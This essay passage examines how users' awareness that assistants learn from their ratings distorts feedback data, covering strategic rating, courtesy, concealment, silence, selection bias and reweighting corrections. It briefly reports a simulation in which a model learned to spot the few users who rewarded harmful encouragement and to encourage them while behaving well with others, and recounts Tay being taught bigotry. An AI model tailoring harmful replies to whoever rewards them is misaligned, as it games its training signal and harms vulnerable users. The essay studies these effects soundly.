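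In their main example, a platform assumes each person likes only horror films, only comedies, or everything. Suppose a user enjoys 80 per cent of the horror films and 20 per cent of the comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the platform will conclude she likes everything and show her equal numbers of each, so she will enjoy half of what she sees. If she ignores all the comedies, it will show her almost nothing but horror, and she will enjoy nearly 80 per cent. The platform also gains, because she clicks on more of what it shows her.

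Now suppose the platform decides to show fewer toxic films, most of which are horror. According to its data she never clicks on comedies, so it expects to lose almost all her clicks. But once the platform mostly offers comedies, she has no reason to ignore the ones she likes. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can expect a change to lose clicks when it would gain them. The error can be large even if the platform changes its algorithm only slightly and has a very flexible model of its users. The platform could have predicted the effect well if its users were naive.

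Giving the platform a richer set of user models can also backfire. If a user was relying on the platform to misread her and the new models correct that mistake, she may switch to behaviour that is worse for the platform.

ChatGPT differs from this platform in that a rating OpenAI uses for training is combined with those of many other people, so it hardly affects the replies the rater later gets. Self-interest therefore gives people little reason to rate strategically. However, Treiman and colleagues' participants taught the AI even without a self-interested reason, and saved memory gives people such a reason. Someone buying whisky for a colleague might tell the assistant that it's a present so that it doesn't later recommend whisky bars.

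Cen and colleagues also assume that users know exactly how the platform works, and they expect the problems to be worse if users are mistaken. The short-term benefits seem especially fragile, because they depend on the user having a good idea of how the platform will respond. For example, a user who believes that ChatGPT learns from each message as it arrives might spend an evening correcting its grammar to improve its replies to everyone. The corrections won't improve anyone's replies the next day, and to the provider, the user will seem to have wanted help with grammar.

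### Teaching, courtesy, concealment and silence

Knowing or suspecting that a model is learning could distort its training data in at least four ways.

| Distortion | What people do | Evidence with assistants | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Respond in the way they think will make the model behave better, or worse | One early chatbot; otherwise inferred | Ultimatum-game experiments |
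| Courtesy | Rate or reply more kindly than they feel | People say they are polite; inflated ratings are inferred | Experiments on older computers |
| Concealment | Leave out or change facts | Shown in interviews and a small test; the effect on trained models is inferred | Social media comments about AI |
| Silence | Don't rate the reply, or don't have the conversation | Low rating rates are well documented; the link with embarrassment is inferred | Studies of chilling effects |

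Microsoft's Tay, an early chatbot, learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Models are now trained periodically, so a group of pranksters would have to wait much longer to see any effect and would probably have less influence.

Whether people give worse data when they know they are teaching a model depends on what the developer wants to learn. Treiman told GovTech that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and that this could make the car dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. A car needs to predict what other drivers actually do. But a developer who wants to know how an assistant *should* behave may learn more from people who are trying to set a good example. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the £9,000 debt that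 her gambling looks like an addiction. She hates reading this but clicks thumbs-up because she thinks other gamblers should hear it. The developer would be wrong to conclude that she enjoyed the reply, but her click may still improve the model.

In a classic 1999 study of courtesy towards computers, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did. A thumbs-up button directly beneath a reply creates a similar situation, and many users say they are polite to AI. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which examined typed feedback in two large collections of chats, reports that users' later messages often contained negative feedback and rarely contained positive feedback. These users don't seem very worried about being rude, but people with a bad answer have to complain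 to get a better one, while satisfied people can just leave. Courtesy could therefore still inflate ratings at the end of a chat. A provider could test this by asking some people for a rating inside the chat and others on a separate page.

Many people conceal things from assistants, and the effect on training depends on what they conceal. In a social media comment quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), one person considers using an AI tool in a private browser to limit tracking. If this works at all, it hides the person's identity and leaves the conversation intact. Hiding the problem they want help with does more harm to the data. If the woman with the debt asks only about "overspending" and clicks thumbs-down on sensible budgeting advice, she teaches the model to avoid a good answer.

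### Who rates assistants, and why

People rarely rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports on 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations and rated something in only 2 per cent of them. They gave roughly 200 ratings in total, about one for every two people.

Typed feedback is also scarce. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a study of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in just under 4 per cent, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users to find out why and identified four barriers: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is a barrier when, for example, someone can't check a tax calculation and so can't say whether it is right. The researchers then built an interface with six feedback aids, and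 20 people gave better and more frequent feedback with it than with ChatGPT's normal interface.

None of the four barriers is shame or fear of being watched. But the interviews concentrated on tasks such as coding, image editing and research, where people have less to be ashamed of, so they don't show that embarrassment is unimportant. It probably matters, because someone who knows that rating one reply can release the whole conversation for training might well decide not to complain if the conversation includes a confession.

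The people who do rate replies may also be unusually unhappy. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system for which only 34 per cent of ratings were positive, although estimated true satisfaction was 83 per cent. The second figure is a statistical correction, not a direct measurement, but a gap this large suggests that ratings can make a system look much worse than it is. Embarrassment could make a system look better than it is, by hiding failures on the subjects people least want to discuss.

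### When embarrassing chats go unrated

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 chats, 900 about ordinary matters and 100 about something embarrassing. People are less satisfied with the embarrassing chats and much less likely to rate them.

| | Ordinary chats | Embarrassing chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 810 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 860 (86%) |
| Ratings | 90 (10%) | 1 (1%) | 91 |
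| Positive ratings, on average | 81 | 0.5 | 81.5 (about 90%) |

The developer measures satisfaction of about 90 per cent when it is really 86 per cent, which is a fairly small error. The more serious problem is that the developer would hardly notice that the assistant fails half of the users in embarrassing chats, because these account for one chat in ten but only one rating in 91.

The developer may also choose the wrong improvements. Raising satisfaction with embarrassing chats from 50 to 70 per cent would satisfy 20 more people but raise the measured figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. A developer who trusted the ratings would instead choose to raise satisfaction with ordinary chats from 90 to 91 per cent, which would raise the measured figure by about one point but satisfy only nine more people.

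Rare ratings can still strongly affect how a model treats the people who give them. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. If most of the few gamblers who rate their chats enjoy hearing that they have no problem, a model could learn to tell gamblers this.

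### Correcting the ratings

One remedy is to reweight the ratings by topic. The developer calculates the share of positive ratings for each topic, then averages these shares, weighting each by how common the topic is among *all* chats. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 per cent, which is correct.

With only one rating from an embarrassing chat, however, the estimate would be either 81 or 91 per cent. To estimate satisfaction with embarrassing chats to within about 10 percentage points, the developer would need roughly 100 such ratings, which would take about 100,000 chats in all. That many chats would be easy for a large provider to collect but much harder for a small one.

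More chats won't help if satisfied and dissatisfied people on the same topic differ in how often they rate. Suppose 1.5 per cent of people who are satisfied with an embarrassing chat rate it, but only 0.5 per cent of those who are dissatisfied do, because a complaint might make someone read the chat. The average rating rate is still 1 per cent, but three-quarters of the ratings will be positive, and the reweighted estimate will be 88.5 per cent, with most of the error remaining.

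Morandi and Viswanathan explain why ratings alone can't show how many people were satisfied. If 1,000 chats produce 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, the developer can't tell which of several situations led to those ratings. Perhaps 400 people were satisfied and 600 were not, and 5 per cent of each group clicked. Or 900 might have been satisfied, and 20 of them clicked, along with 30 of the 100 who were dissatisfied.

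Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of true satisfaction and simulating which replies people rated. The raw ratings were wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that used rough outside information about how often people respond was wrong by 4 to 13 points, while corrections without it were wrong by 22 to 33. They say any provider can get this information from its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But as the 50 clicks show, these counts depend on both how many people are unhappy and how readily unhappy people click, so the provider still has to assume or measure one of the two.

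The company could measure response rates better by asking for ratings in a random sample of chats. Suppose it asks in all 1,000 of the chats above, and 60 per cent of people answer after ordinary chats but only 20 per cent after embarrassing ones. It would then have 20 ratings of embarrassing chats instead of one, although the people who refuse to answer could still differ from those who agree. Asking someone for a rating just after they have described their gambling might also remind them that the company is there and make them say less next time.

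People might rate more freely if the provider separated ratings from their accounts, since anonymity made people more willing to join research studies. But the conversation may still identify them, and if ratings are fully anonymous, the provider can't tell 500 users from one person who submits 500 ratings. A safer option is to keep only the rating and the general topic. The provider could then learn, for example, that half of the chats about embarrassing topics get bad ratings, but it couldn't find out why or train a model on the replies.

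Providers can also estimate satisfaction from the tone of what people type. In the Cider Chat study, this method could cover about 67 per cent of conversations, compared with 2 per cent for ratings. But it may mistake a polite "thanks" for satisfaction, and users may start to manage their tone once they learn that software is assessing it. Cen and colleagues warn of a similar cycle on social media, where a platform that stops trusting "likes" may measure how long people look at each post, until users find out and change how they scroll.

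As with safety monitoring, telling users less would keep their behaviour more natural but weaken informed consent. Treiman and colleagues recommend documenting how disclosure changes people's behaviour and accounting for those changes. For instance, a provider could compare ratings from people who did and did not open its explanation of training, though the two groups would probably differ in other ways too.

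Cen and colleagues would rather remove the reason to be strategic. They call a platform trustworthy if users do at least as well by responding naturally as by planning ahead, and if natural responses give them some minimum benefit. Without the second condition, a platform that recommended only films everyone hates would qualify, because planning ahead would gain users nothing. To meet both conditions, they suggest offering people a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. An assistant could have one button for "this helped me" and another for "assistants should answer like this", so that the woman with the debt could approve of a painful reply without pretending that she liked it. But this would only help with people who are willing to click, and those who fear that a rating will draw attention to their chat would still have a reason not to.
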